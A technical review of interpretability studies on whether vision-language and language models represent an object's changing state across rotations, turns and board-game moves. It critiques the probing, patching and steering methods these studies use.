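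The text version of the main task replaces the pictures with a grid of symbols and is somewhat easier because it leaves out the direction of the holes. In this version, the gap between accuracy on the steps and accuracy on the holes nearly disappears for o3 and reverses for Claude Opus 4.1, which found all the holes in at least 2% of the problems without listing the right steps. A different sequence of unfolding steps can sometimes produce the same holes, or the model may have worked out the holes without relying on its list. Either way, a model's stated steps are not a reliable record of the operations it applied.

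## Whether the model forms the object's state after each step

When a model receives a picture of an F and an instruction to rotate it, the input doesn't show the rotated F. If the model represents the new state, it has to build that representation at some token position and layer. In most VLMs, the way attention works rules out many of these places.

### Where an updated state can be

Write hᵢˡ for the activation vector at position i after layer l. To decide how much position i takes from position j, a layer computes a score and adds a mask to it, which *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) writes as

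C(i, j) = 0 if j ≤ i, and −∞ otherwise

A score of −∞ becomes an attention weight of zero, so position i takes nothing from later positions. Each layer therefore has the form

hᵢˡ = Fˡ(h₁ˡ⁻¹, h₂ˡ⁻¹, …, hᵢˡ⁻¹)

Each layer computes the vector at position i from the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to i, so at every layer that vector depends only on tokens 1 to i. If the picture of the F fills positions 1 to 400 and the instructions start at position 401, changing "rotate" to "mirror" leaves every activation at the first 400 positions unchanged. Those positions can therefore encode the F in the picture, but not the F that results from the instruction.

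Researchers can use this to check their data by training a probe on the image tokens to predict the final state. If the operations vary independently of the picture, the probe can't do better than a guess based on the starting state. If it does better, the pictures must contain information about the instructions.

The same argument applies from one instruction to the next. The activations at the line break after the second operation are the same whatever the third operation is, so a probe's accuracy there can't come from the final answer. The last position could hold any of the states, and the model might compute them all there, so a low score at the line breaks doesn't rule out that the model forms the intermediate states.

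In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) measured how much a question changes the activations of image tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the question came after the image, the activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to those for the image alone. The system prompt, a fixed text at the start, caused the remaining difference. When the question came before the image, the similarity fell to 0.86 on average and to 0.62 for the most affected patches.

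They also blocked attention from the answer position to the image in all 36 layers. When the question came last, this didn't change accuracy, while blocking attention to the question lowered it by 5.6 percentage points. So the answer probably depended on visual information that had already reached the text tokens, much as in the text-mediated route that Salazar and colleagues found. However, the model got only 58.8% right even without blocking, and some of those answers may have been guesses that didn't need the image.

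One way around the restriction is to put the instruction first, but this tends to hurt performance. On NaturalBench, a benchmark that gives credit only for getting a whole group of related questions right, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% with the question last and 27.0% with the question first. Another way is to change the mask so that image tokens can attend to later text, as *Seeing is Understanding* (2025) does. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) also changes the mask, but only to let image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so an instruction that follows the image still can't affect them.

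A third way is to show the image again after the question. In *Replay Before You Reply*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated both the image and the question, which raised the average score of each of the 12 models they tested by 0.1 to 1.7 points. To test whether the added positions hold useful information, they placed a second block after the question, followed by "Answer:", and let the model attend only to the block and that word when it chose an option. When the block was a second copy of the image, the model kept 81% to 103% of the accuracy it normally gains from seeing the image and question.

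The block helped even when it showed nothing relevant. With a picture of random noise, Qwen2.5-VL models scored 21.1 to 33.4 points higher than with the word "Answer:" alone. The gains from irrelevant blocks mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues stopped the block from attending to the original image and question, so the model must have stored information in the block's positions. But the test measures only which option the model chooses, so that information may have been just the answer. A researcher could test whether a model can hold a picture-like state there by showing it an F, then an instruction to rotate it, then a noise image, and probing the noise image's tokens for the grid cells that the rotated F would fill.

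### Turning around in a room described in words

Yang and colleagues did the most detailed study of states over several steps, using only text. In their benchmark, VRUBench, a viewer stands in a room and turns on the spot. For example, the viewer sees a table, turns right by 90° and sees a book, turns left by 180° and sees an apple, then turns right by 90° again. The model has to say what the viewer sees now, which is the table. If the viewer ends up facing a new direction, the correct answer is "unknown".

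A program generates the sequences. Each turn is to the left or right by 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° or 360°, and each new view gets one of 100 household objects. There are 19,591 sequences: 4,614 with two turns, 4,977 with three, and 5,000 each with four and five. Twenty master's students answered a sample of 10,000 without a mistake.

The models' scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a simple strategy would achieve, and the paper gives no such baseline. It says only that the turns are random. If all five angles are equally common, it is possible to work out how often the answer is "unknown" after n turns. The last turn must change the viewer's direction, which has a probability of 3/5. Going backward from there, each of the n − 1 earlier views must also differ from the final one, which has a probability of 4/5 each time. So the share of "unknown" answers is

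0.6 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

A slightly better strategy looks only at the last turn. If it is 0° or 360°, which happens 40% of the time, the viewer still sees the last object named. Otherwise the strategy answers "unknown". This gets 40 percentage points more than always answering "unknown", without keeping track of any direction. The table compares both strategies with some of the models:

| | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns | Average |
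| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Always "unknown"* | 48% | 38% | 31% | 25% | 35% |
| *Last turn only* | 88% | 78% | 71% | 65% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 52.7% | 40.0% | 33.4% | 25.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.3% | 49.1% | 48.4% | 44.2% | 48.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (no vision) | 88.6% | 74.2% | 67.5% | 62.3% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.3% | 61.3% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, with written reasoning | 85.6% | 62.4% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 63.2% |
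| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.5% | 71.0% | 67.5% | 64.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, with written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.2% | 77.2% | 73.2% | 69.7% | 75.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with written reasoning | 93.2% | 90.3% | 85.7% | 76.7% | 86.3% |

Qwen2.5-VL-3B did little better than a program that always prints "unknown". Without written reasoning, no model's average was more than a point above that of the last-turn strategy. Qwen2.5-32B, a language model without vision, had a similar pattern across the four lengths. The scores show neither that the models track direction nor that they use the last-turn strategy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B at least sometimes doesn't use it, because in one example that Yang and colleagues print, the last turn is 0° and the model still names the wrong object.

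In about a quarter of the benchmark's questions, the last turn brings the viewer back to an earlier view. These questions are the most informative because the last-turn strategy gets all of them wrong. We would learn much more from separate scores for them than from the average.

Written reasoning greatly improved the score of the biggest open VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B, to almost 97%, far above what either simple strategy could reach. In one example, the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B calls the starting direction 0° and writes down the new angle after each turn, so it doesn't have to keep the intermediate states in its activations alone. The smaller models benefited less, and Qwen3-VL-4B fell from 48.4% to 43.1%. Their gains shrank or disappeared on longer sequences, perhaps partly because Yang and colleagues cut off the reasoning after 1,024 tokens.

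### What the probes decode

Yang and colleagues probed the line break after each turn and could decode the turn's direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers. The more interesting variable is the viewer's orientation, which is one of four compass directions, with the starting direction set to 0°.

Orientation was much harder to decode, and no model reached high accuracy at any layer. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose until about layer 20 of 28 and then fell. Small neural networks scored higher than linear probes but gave the same pattern. Yang and colleagues conclude that the early and middle layers compute the orientation and the later ones use it to choose an answer.

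The paper gives one orientation score per layer for all turns together, so first turns count as much as fifth turns. This is a problem because the orientation after the first turn depends on only one operation. A viewer who has turned right by 90° is at 90°, and a model can represent that without using earlier states.

How much this matters is easy to estimate if the angles are equally common. Suppose a probe can detect only the latest turn. Its best guess is that the viewer was facing the starting direction beforehand. That is always true before the first turn, but true only 40% of the time before the second:

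| Turn | Share of the activations | Accuracy from the latest turn alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 28% | 40% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% |
| 4 | 14% | 26% |
| 5 | 7% | 25% |

Across all turns, this probe would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so an overall accuracy of 50% would not be evidence that the model adds up turns. A linear probe would need the activations to represent direction and angle jointly, because turning right by 90° and turning left by 270° result in the same orientation. But that only requires combining two words from the same line.

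A model could also infer some of the viewer's orientation by matching repeated mentions of an object, without tracking the turns. If the viewer sees the table from the starting view again before the latest turn, the viewer must have been facing the starting direction at that point. Scores from the third turn onward, in sequences where no object has appeared twice, would be much better evidence that the model keeps a running state.

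Accuracy may also fall after layer 20 for a simpler reason. The top layers at each position mainly help predict the next token, which after these line breaks is always the start of "Observation", and the orientation doesn't help predict that. The model chooses its answer at the end of the prompt, so a decline at the earlier line breaks is weak evidence about how it makes that choice.

### The attention heads that choose the answer

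Yang and colleagues next used path patching to look for the attention heads that most affect the answer. They paired each sequence with a copy whose last turn goes the other way, and kept only pairs with different correct answers. In the run on the original sequence, they replaced one head's output with its output from the run on the copy and measured how far the answer shifted.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only a few of the 784 heads had much effect, and nearly all of them were in layers 21 to 28. The researchers describe four of these heads by what they attend to at the end of the prompt:

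- Head 22.1 (head 1 in layer 22) attends to all the candidate answers, including "unknown" when the prompt's objects don't settle the question.
- Heads 23.11 and 26.14 attend mostly to the answer that the model goes on to give.
- Head 27.14 attends strongly to the word "unknown". The attention largely disappears if the prompt uses "sad" or "cannot" in its place, but returns for the Chinese word for "unknown".

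Removing the 12 most important heads lowered accuracy from 48.7% to 34.6%, while removing 12 random heads lowered it only to 47.7%. But a model that always answered "unknown" would score about 34.6%, so the removal may have taken away the ability to name any object from the prompt, not just the right one. Removing the same heads in a task that requires copying a word but no turning would help settle this.

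Early layers may still contribute to the output even though no important heads were found there. The researchers measured each head's effect on the output while keeping all other components fixed. If an early head passes the orientation to a later head, this method blocks that route, so the early head appears not to matter.

The method also covers only the last turn. Yang and colleagues give a good reason for this, which is that reversing an earlier turn would contradict the objects named afterward. But the experiment therefore can't show which heads, if any, carry the orientation from one turn to the next.

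### Do the models lose the link between direction and object?

Yang and colleagues interpret their results as a failure of binding. They think a model works out which way the viewer is facing but can't connect that direction with the object seen there, so it names the wrong object. Their main evidence is that orientation is partly decodable, but the answers are often wrong.

The kinds of mistakes don't fit this account especially well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown" 65.8% of the time, although that should be the right answer to only about 35% of the questions. So in at least 30% of cases it answered "unknown" when the prompt contained the answer, and these cases make up about three-fifths or more of its mistakes. Removing head 27.14 reduced the share of "unknown" answers to 40.7%, but the paper doesn't report whether accuracy improved.

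A model might answer "unknown" because it represents the direction but can't link it to the object, so binding could still be the problem. But it might also answer "unknown" because it no longer represents the direction, or because it gives that answer too readily. To tell these apart, a researcher could compare the probe's accuracy on questions the model got right with its accuracy on those it got wrong. If the model represents the direction and fails only at binding, the probe should be about equally accurate on both.

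A model can sometimes answer correctly without binding. In the researchers' main illustration of the heads, the viewer sees a trash can, turns left by 90° and sees a plant, turns back to the trash can, and turns left by 90° again. The model correctly answers "plant". It could get this answer without representing any direction, by finding the earlier place where "trash can" was followed by the same turn and copying the next object.

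The researchers also fine-tuned the 32 most important heads on 19,641 new sequences. Accuracy rose from 48.7% to 78.7% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from 37.6% to 80.1% for the 3-billion-parameter version. They take this as support for their account of what these heads do. But the last-turn strategy alone would give about 75% accuracy, and the training sequences come from the same generator, so most of the improvement could come from learning that strategy. The paper also doesn't compare these heads with 32 randomly chosen ones.

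Fine-tuning the whole 7-billion-parameter model raised its score to 96.3%, which the last-turn strategy can't explain. It also damaged other abilities, lowering the score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 49.2% to 35.8%, compared with 48.4% after fine-tuning only the selected heads. So this kind of model can learn the task almost completely, but the study doesn't examine whether the activations of the fully trained version represent the updated orientation after each turn.

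It's unclear how much of this would carry over to rotating an object, because VRUBench tracks a viewpoint and the objects in the room never change. The whole state is one of four directions, with no shape to transform. The order of the turns doesn't affect the final direction, so a model could add up all the angles at the end without tracking the direction after each one. That wouldn't work for the F, where the order of the operations matters.

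### Predicting what a string looks like upside down

RotOutBench, the benchmark from *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, applies only one transformation to what is in the picture, a 180° rotation, so there is no intermediate state to look for. It can still show whether a model forms the first new state, which the model must be able to do to update the object step by step.

The main part of the benchmark has 342 strings of one to five characters, all made from b, d, p, q, 6 and 9. Upside down, each of these characters looks like another one in the set. The program replaces every character with its partner and reverses the order:

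rot(c₁c₂…cₙ) = ρ(cₙ)…ρ(c₂)ρ(c₁)

where ρ swaps b with q, d with p, and 6 with 9. So "6b" becomes "q9". As noted earlier, Wang and colleagues found six models that could read the strings in both orientations but almost never predicted the rotated reading from the original. Here are the scores of those six, including a test that gave the original string as text:

| Model | Reads original | Reads rotated | Predicts from picture | Predicts from text |
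| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.3% | 94.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-9B | 96.2% | 96.2% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 98.8% | 99.1% | 2.0% | not tested |
| MiniCPM-V-2.6 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 95.3% | 96.5% | 6.1% | 3.2% |

A model can earn the scores in the second column without understanding rotation, because every character turns into another ordinary character. A rotated "6b", for example, looks like "q9", so the model only has to read the characters it sees.

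The prediction scores, though very low, may still overstate the models' ability. Some strings, such as "69", look the same upside down, so a model can get them right by copying the visible string. The benchmark includes all 36 two-character strings, six of which are like this, and a random sample of 100 four-character strings would typically include about three more. A model that always copied would therefore score between 2% and 3%. Only MiniCPM-V-4.5, with 21 correct strings out of 342, clearly did better.

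The mistakes suggest that some models apply only part of the rule. In the failures Wang and colleagues print, several models reverse the order of the characters without rotating them, answering "b6" for "6b" instead of "q9". One version of the prompt explained that the order reverses and each character changes to its rotated counterpart, but scores stayed at or below 3.2%. None of the prompts listed the counterparts. Adding such a list would show whether the models fail because they can't match a character to its rotated counterpart or because they can't apply the change to a whole string.

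The benchmark also has 68 pictures that seem to show something else when turned upside down. The models did better on these, correctly predicting what the rotated picture would show in 8.8% to 26.5% of cases. When they saw the rotated picture, they were right in 41.2% to 58.8% of cases. These questions have several acceptable answers, and a model might guess some of them or remember a well-known illusion. When the models had to choose the rotated version of a picture from four options, none scored more than 1.5 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing.

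### A rotated state or shared wording?

Wang and colleagues then looked inside one of the models, Qwen3.5-VL-9B, to see whether it formed the rotated state but failed to report it. At every layer, they took the activation at the answer position while the model was trying to predict the rotated string. They compared it with activations from three other runs, using cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity:

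| Run | Input | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Original picture | What string would you read if this image were rotated by 180°? |
| Direct reading | Rotated picture | What string do you read? |
| Matched reading | Rotated picture | This image has already been rotated by 180°. What string do you read now? |
| Text-only prediction | Original string as text | What string would you read if this string were rotated by 180°? |

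The prediction run was closest to matched reading. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model partly approaches the state it would be in if it saw the rotated picture.

However, the matched question also mentions an image and a rotation of 180°, so the similarity could come from the wording. This is a serious concern because the matched and direct reading runs use the same rotated picture and differ only in their questions. If the prediction run is closer to one than to the other, the difference must come from the question. Text-only prediction shares even more of the wording, but it has no picture, which could easily explain its greater distance.

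A small example shows how the wording could produce this result. Suppose an activation has three numbers, representing the mention of a rotation, the original string and the rotated string. A model that hasn't rotated the string might have the activation (10, 1, 0) in the prediction run, (10, 0, 1) in matched reading and (0, 0, 1) in direct reading. The cosine similarity between prediction and matched reading is 100/101, or about 0.99, while the similarity between prediction and direct reading is 0. The similarity to matched reading is high because both activations include the mention of a rotation, even though the prediction activation contains nothing about the rotated string.

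The comparison lacks a control run that pairs the original picture with the matched question, which falsely implies that the picture has already been rotated. In the example, that run would also give (10, 1, 0), which is even closer to the prediction run. If the real model gave the same result, there would be no reason to think that it had formed a rotated state. Another test would keep the matched question and compare the prediction run for "6b" with runs on pictures of "q9" and other two-character strings. A rotated state should be closer to "q9" than to the others. Without these comparisons, the cosine distances don't establish that the model represents the rotated string.

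Wang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the prediction run, comparing the scores for the original string with those for the rotated one. In the late layers, the scores shifted toward the original, and the rotated string did not have a stable lead in most examples at any point. They describe this as a mismatch between a partly rotated state and a readout that falls back on the original string. But if the similarity comes from the wording, the model may have no rotated state to read out.

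The readout may not be returning to the original string, either. One of the two measures averages the scores of all the characters in a string at a single position, so it ignores their order. If each character is its own token, "6b" and "b6" get the same score, and a model about to give the common wrong answer "b6" would appear to favor the original "6b". The other measure looks only at the first token and compares just two candidates, neither of which is "b6". Including the reversed string as a third candidate would show whether the model is copying the original or applying half of the rule.

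Finally, the answer position paid less attention to the image and more to the instructions during prediction than during either kind of reading. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model's answer is less firmly based on the picture, but acknowledge that this doesn't prove the model ignores the image. A model that rotated the string correctly might show the same pattern. The image tokens can't contain the rotated string, so the model would have to form it at the instruction tokens or later, and we would expect the answer position to attend there.

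## Whether the answer depends on the encoded state

A model can encode an object's state and still answer without using it, as seems to have happened with the truck's turn signal in the study by Theodoridis and colleagues. So even a probe that decoded every state of the F correctly wouldn't show that the model's answer depends on those states.

Researchers test this by editing the activations. The usual argument goes like this:

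1. A probe can decode the state from the activations.
2. When researchers edit the activations to encode a different state, the answer changes.
3. The new answer is the one that the different state implies.
4. Therefore the model uses the state to work out its answer.

Kang and colleagues argued this way when adding a spatial ID to an object's name switched a model's answer between "left" and "right".

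Step 1 can fail even when the probe is accurate. If every F starts upright, a probe for the state may decode the composite transformation instead. An edit along the probe's direction could then replace one composite with another, and the answer would change as predicted even if the model never represented a turned F.

Step 3 rules out the simplest alternative, which is that the edit damages the activations and the model starts to guess. It doesn't rule out an edit that promotes the new answer directly. If the correct answer is "left", a vector that encodes "this object is on the left" has the same effect as one that makes the word "left" more likely. A question about two objects, such as whether a dog is to the left or right of a cat, can distinguish the two kinds of vector. Adding the vector to the dog's activations should favor "left" either way. Adding it to the cat's should favor "right"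 if the vector encodes a location, but "left" if it only promotes the word.

### Editing in the wrong place

A model may use the state even when an edit has no effect, because the edit may have been made in the wrong place. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studies how VLMs answer when a picture conflicts with what language would lead them to expect. Replacing the activation at the last token position left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged across nine models. Replacing only the text tokens changed at most 2%. In three larger models, replacing the image tokens alone had the full effect. A researcher who had edited only the last position would have missed this effect, just as Cui and colleagues would have missed the order information if they had edited only the squares and not the background.

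Whether editing the encoded state changes the answer also depends on the layer. Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, asked ten VLMs with 4 to 32 billion parameters which quarter of a photo an object was in. For each quarter, they averaged the activations at the object's name. They added five times the difference between the average for another quarter and the average for the correct one. In roughly the first eight layers, this switched the answer no more often than a random vector of the same length did. In the layer where the edit worked best, which was later in every model, it switched the answer 8 to 33 percentage points more often than the random vector. Wang and Xu conclude that the early location code doesn't yet influence the answer. Another possibility is that later layers take the location from the image again and outweigh the edit.

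This experiment supports step 3 fairly well. The answer was an option letter, and the object's name came before the options, so the vectors couldn't contain the letters. Edits along the wrong axis, or at other words, had almost no effect.

It also shows why researchers should check the answers a model writes, not just its next-token scores. When the prompt asked Janus-Pro-7B to describe where it saw the object, the edit switched the highest-scoring letter 40 points more often than a random vector did. But steering didn't change the accuracy of the model's written responses.

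A test can also miss an effect of the edit. When the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step", the edit almost never changed which letter scored highest in eight of the ten models. But models given that prompt normally write some reasoning before they answer, so the next token isn't the answer. When Wang and Xu repeated the edit in three models at the point where the answer letter was due, it raised the target letter's score.

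### Activations that never occur naturally

Step 4 assumes that the model could have produced the edited activations on its own. This is often false, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. For example, the code (cos a, sin a) for the F's angle places every orientation on a circle of radius 1. If a researcher copies only the first number from an upright F, (1, 0), into the activation for an F at 90°, (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which lies outside the circle and encodes no orientation. Setting both numbers to zero doesn't give a valid orientation either.

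Grant and colleagues proved a general version of this for edits that replace some coordinates and keep others. They also found that three common editing methods produce activations that differ measurably from natural ones. An obvious concern is that strong edits, such as Kang and colleagues' scaled-up spatial IDs, may also produce unnatural activations.

Much of this does no harm. If the next step of the computation multiplies the activation by a matrix W, any added vector v with Wv = 0 simply disappears:

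W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

An edit is misleading when it activates a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs but happens to produce the expected answer. The researcher would then mistake this pathway for the model's normal method.

To find out how well researchers could detect such cases, Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built hidden routes into four text-only language models with up to 7 billion parameters. (They are not the Liu and Chen who edited the collision model.) In the simplest version, each added unit computes

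a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a direction and b is slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and only an edit can activate it. By switching the units off again, the researchers could tell which edits had depended on them.

The models had to choose between singular and plural verbs, or between "he" and "she". Some edits used a direction that the researchers had trained to produce the target answer. On the pronoun task, in the versions where the hidden route pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, that route produced most of the effect in 81% to 100% of the successful edits that used a trained direction.

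Checking whether the edited activation was close to natural ones didn't help identify misleading edits, and did worse than guessing on the pronoun task. A better test was to repeat the run while keeping every later neuron within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for the answer then shrinks, the edit relied on abnormal activity. But this test was unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

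In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful edits. On the verb task in unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, it flagged about 30% of successful edits from a search designed to avoid the direction the model normally uses. So the objection is most serious for directions that researchers have trained to change the answer. It is probably weaker for whole vectors copied from another natural run, but this remains uncertain because the test misses unusual combinations.

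### Editing the state halfway through

In multi-step problems, the researcher can edit the state after the first operation and let the model complete the remaining steps. If the model updates a state step by step, it should apply the remaining rules to the edited state. This test is stricter than editing the final state, because an edit that only makes a particular answer more likely will usually favor the wrong one.

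Take an upright F and the sequence R, M, R, which normally gives "mirrored, 0°". In a second problem, the F starts at 180° and the first operation is M, so after one step it is "mirrored, 180°". The researcher copies the vector at the line break after the first operation from the second problem into the first. M and R are still to come. The possible explanations now predict different answers:

| What the edit does | Predicted answer | Why |
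| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaces the state, and the model applies M and R to it | ordinary, 270° | M gives "ordinary, 180°", then R adds 90° |
| Replaces the first rule, and the model applies M, M, R to its own upright F | ordinary, 90° | The two Ms cancel, leaving R |
| Promotes the copied state as the answer | mirrored, 180° | The remaining rules have no effect |
| Changes nothing that the model uses | mirrored, 0° | R, M, R as before |
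| Damages the activations | no consistent answer | The model guesses or makes unrelated errors |

The copied vector can't contain the second problem's final answer, because the remaining operations come after it. Guessing among the eight states would match the first prediction 12.5% of the time, so a researcher would need many such pairs.

This test doesn't rule out that the vector contains the second problem's starting F and its first rule but not the resulting state, and that the model combines them later. That would also give "ordinary, 270°". A researcher could exclude this possibility by letting the first step be any of the eight composite transformations, so that every start can lead to every state. The researcher then averages the activations over all eight ways of reaching "mirrored, 180°" and subtracts the average over all problems. Each start and each rule occurs once among the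 eight, so if the activations are just the sum of a part for the start and a part for the rule, the difference is zero. Steering with this difference can therefore work only if the activations contain something specific to the resulting state.

A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might compute everything at the last position, or later positions might have received the old state at a layer below the edit. The model might also be unable to do the task, so a sensible first check is to show it a picture of the F in the state "mirrored, 180°" and ask it to apply M and R. If it can't do that, it can't pass the test however it represents the F. This is an obstacle with small open VLMs, which often fail at a single rotation.

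No published study appears to have run this test on a VLM. When Yang and colleagues looked for important attention heads, they reversed only the last turn, so no later turns could be applied to the changed direction. The nearest equivalent is the collision model of Yang Liu and Yuming Chen, which keeps its internal state in 192 numbers and updates them at every time step.

Liu and Chen first checked that the model continued correctly when given the altered velocity as ordinary input. They then fitted a formula that calculates the edit from the objects' positions, their velocities and the desired change. The edit needed four of the 192 directions, and one or two were not enough. The 12 steps after the edit passed the tests in two of three newly trained models. In the third, only 71.1% of the edits without a collision met all the criteria. Random edits of the same size failed in all three.

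We would expect this if later updates acted on the edited state. But the 192 numbers are the collision model's only record of the past, whereas a VLM can still use the picture and the earlier instructions at every layer. The collision model also learned one fixed law of motion, from data that included altered trajectories. In the F problem, a VLM would have to apply whichever rule comes next.

### Othello-GPT

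Researchers have developed these methods furthest on small models that play board games. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million lists of legal Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Leaving one of the four opening moves out of the training data, which removes a quarter of all possible games, raised the error rate to only 0.02% on games with that opening, so memorizing move lists can't explain the model's performance.

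A small neural network could decode what was on each square with an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained model at the same layer. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, but this was because of how the squares were labeled. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a 2023 follow-up by Nanda and colleagues, who found that linear probes work well if the labels are "current player" and "opponent" instead of "black" and "white". A researcher who labeled the F's angle by the wrong convention could likewise miss a state that the model encodes. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game.

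Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that can't arise in a legal game, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This satisfies step 3 much better than a left-or-right question does, because the edit changes one square and the answer is a set of moves that depends on that square and many others. The unreachable boards also rule out the possibility that the edit just switches the model to another game from its training data. But they make the objection about unnatural activations more serious, because no ordinary game would lead the model to encode such a board.

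After an edit, later layers partly restored the original disc because they still received unedited information. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last. A VLM could undo an edit in the same way, so editing a single layer may not be enough.

Even these results don't include a successful mid-sequence edit, because Li and colleagues edited only the position of the most recent move, after which the model just had to predict the legal moves. The usual account, summarized in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), is that the model first updates the board and then derives the legal moves from it. The edits support the second step but don't show what happens when another move follows. The model might apply the capture rule to the edited board, or it might work out the new board from the list of moves.

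### Probes that steer without matching the model

Successful steering is also weak evidence that a probe has found the format the model itself uses. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained small transformers on pairs of games with the same board but different rules. In one variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color, and a player can place a disc next to any of their own. In a model trained on both DelFlank and ordinary Othello, the probes for the two games had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.67. Yet the Othello probe could steer the model's DelFlank board nearly as well as the DelFlank probe.

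Chawla and colleagues conclude that the two games share a board representation. A mismatched probe could still steer this well if only part of the edit needs to follow the model's direction. If the model's direction and the probe's direction each have length 1 and their cosine similarity is 0.67, an edit of strength 5, which Chawla and colleagues used, moves the activation by 3.35 along the model's direction and by 3.71 at right angles to it. The edit succeeds if 3.35 is enough to change the disc and the rest has no effect on later layers, even though the off-target movement is larger. Chawla and colleagues applied the edit at all eight layers and acknowledge that it may be stronger than necessary.

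They also found a small circuit that affects which game's rules the model follows. In another variant, NoMidFlip, only the two end discs of a trapped line change color. Many opening sequences are legal in both NoMidFlip and ordinary Othello. After such openings, moves legal only in ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability that the model gave to moves legal in just one of the two games. Steering the circuit in one direction raised this share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%. Steering a control head had no effect.

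We would like to find a similar pair of edits for the F, one that changes the state and another that changes the rule. But both of these games have the same conditions for a legal move, so their legal moves differ only when their boards differ. The circuit may choose between two boards the model has already worked out, rather than between two ways of updating one board.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) looked for a common structure behind the separate probe directions for each square in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*. Their probe learns a vector rₛ for each square and a vector f꜀ for each possible content, which can be empty, the current player's disc or the opponent's. It converts the activation into a matrix B and calculates

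score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f꜀

With 52 numbers per square and two per content, this probe was as accurate as the linear probes (99%) with 58% as many parameters. To edit a square, the researchers change B by

ΔB = rₛ(f_new − f_old)ᵀ

and convert the change back into activations.

Edits with either kind of probe left almost no errors in the predicted moves, even when they changed several squares at once. However, the researchers tried ten strengths for each edited square in every test case, which makes 100 combinations for two squares. They compared these edits with no edit, but not with edits along random directions given the same number of attempts. Because both probes steer about equally well, these results can't show which structure the model uses, and Lee and colleagues don't claim that the model itself stores the board as squares combined with contents.

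### Spatial puzzles in text

The board-game models were trained only on the game, so their representations may be unusually tidy. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied similar methods to general language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which received no images. The models had to work out where one object is relative to another from a chain of relations, track which way a viewer faces after 2 to 10 turns, and find an object's coordinates after several operations, including moves, rotations and reflections. Each of these three tasks had 200 test problems with four options each, and the models had to answer in one token.

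The table shows accuracy in English, along with the R² of the best linear probe. R² is 1 if the probe predicts the variable perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: accuracy | Probe R² | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Probe R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relative position | 49.0% | 0.37 | 4.0% | 0.38 |
| Facing direction | 28.0% | about 0 | 2.0% | about 0 |
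| Final coordinates | 62.0% | 0.40 | 2.0% | 0.39 |

Llama's accuracy is so far below the 25% expected from guessing that the model probably didn't answer in the required format. Probes of Llama still did about as well as probes of Qwen.

The result for facing direction is informative because the starting direction varied. As with the F, a linear probe can't work out the final direction from separate codes for the start and the total turn, so we would expect the observed R² near zero if the model never combined the two. The result also fits the suspicion that Yang and colleagues' probes owed their partial success to reading the latest turn, which would help much less in sequences of up to ten turns.

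For the coordinates task, An and colleagues changed one operation, such as "move left" to "move right", and copied activations from the changed run into the original one. The output shifted toward the coordinates that the changed instructions lead to, most strongly when they copied activations from layers 14 to 18. They don't report how often the model output those coordinates or which token positions they edited.

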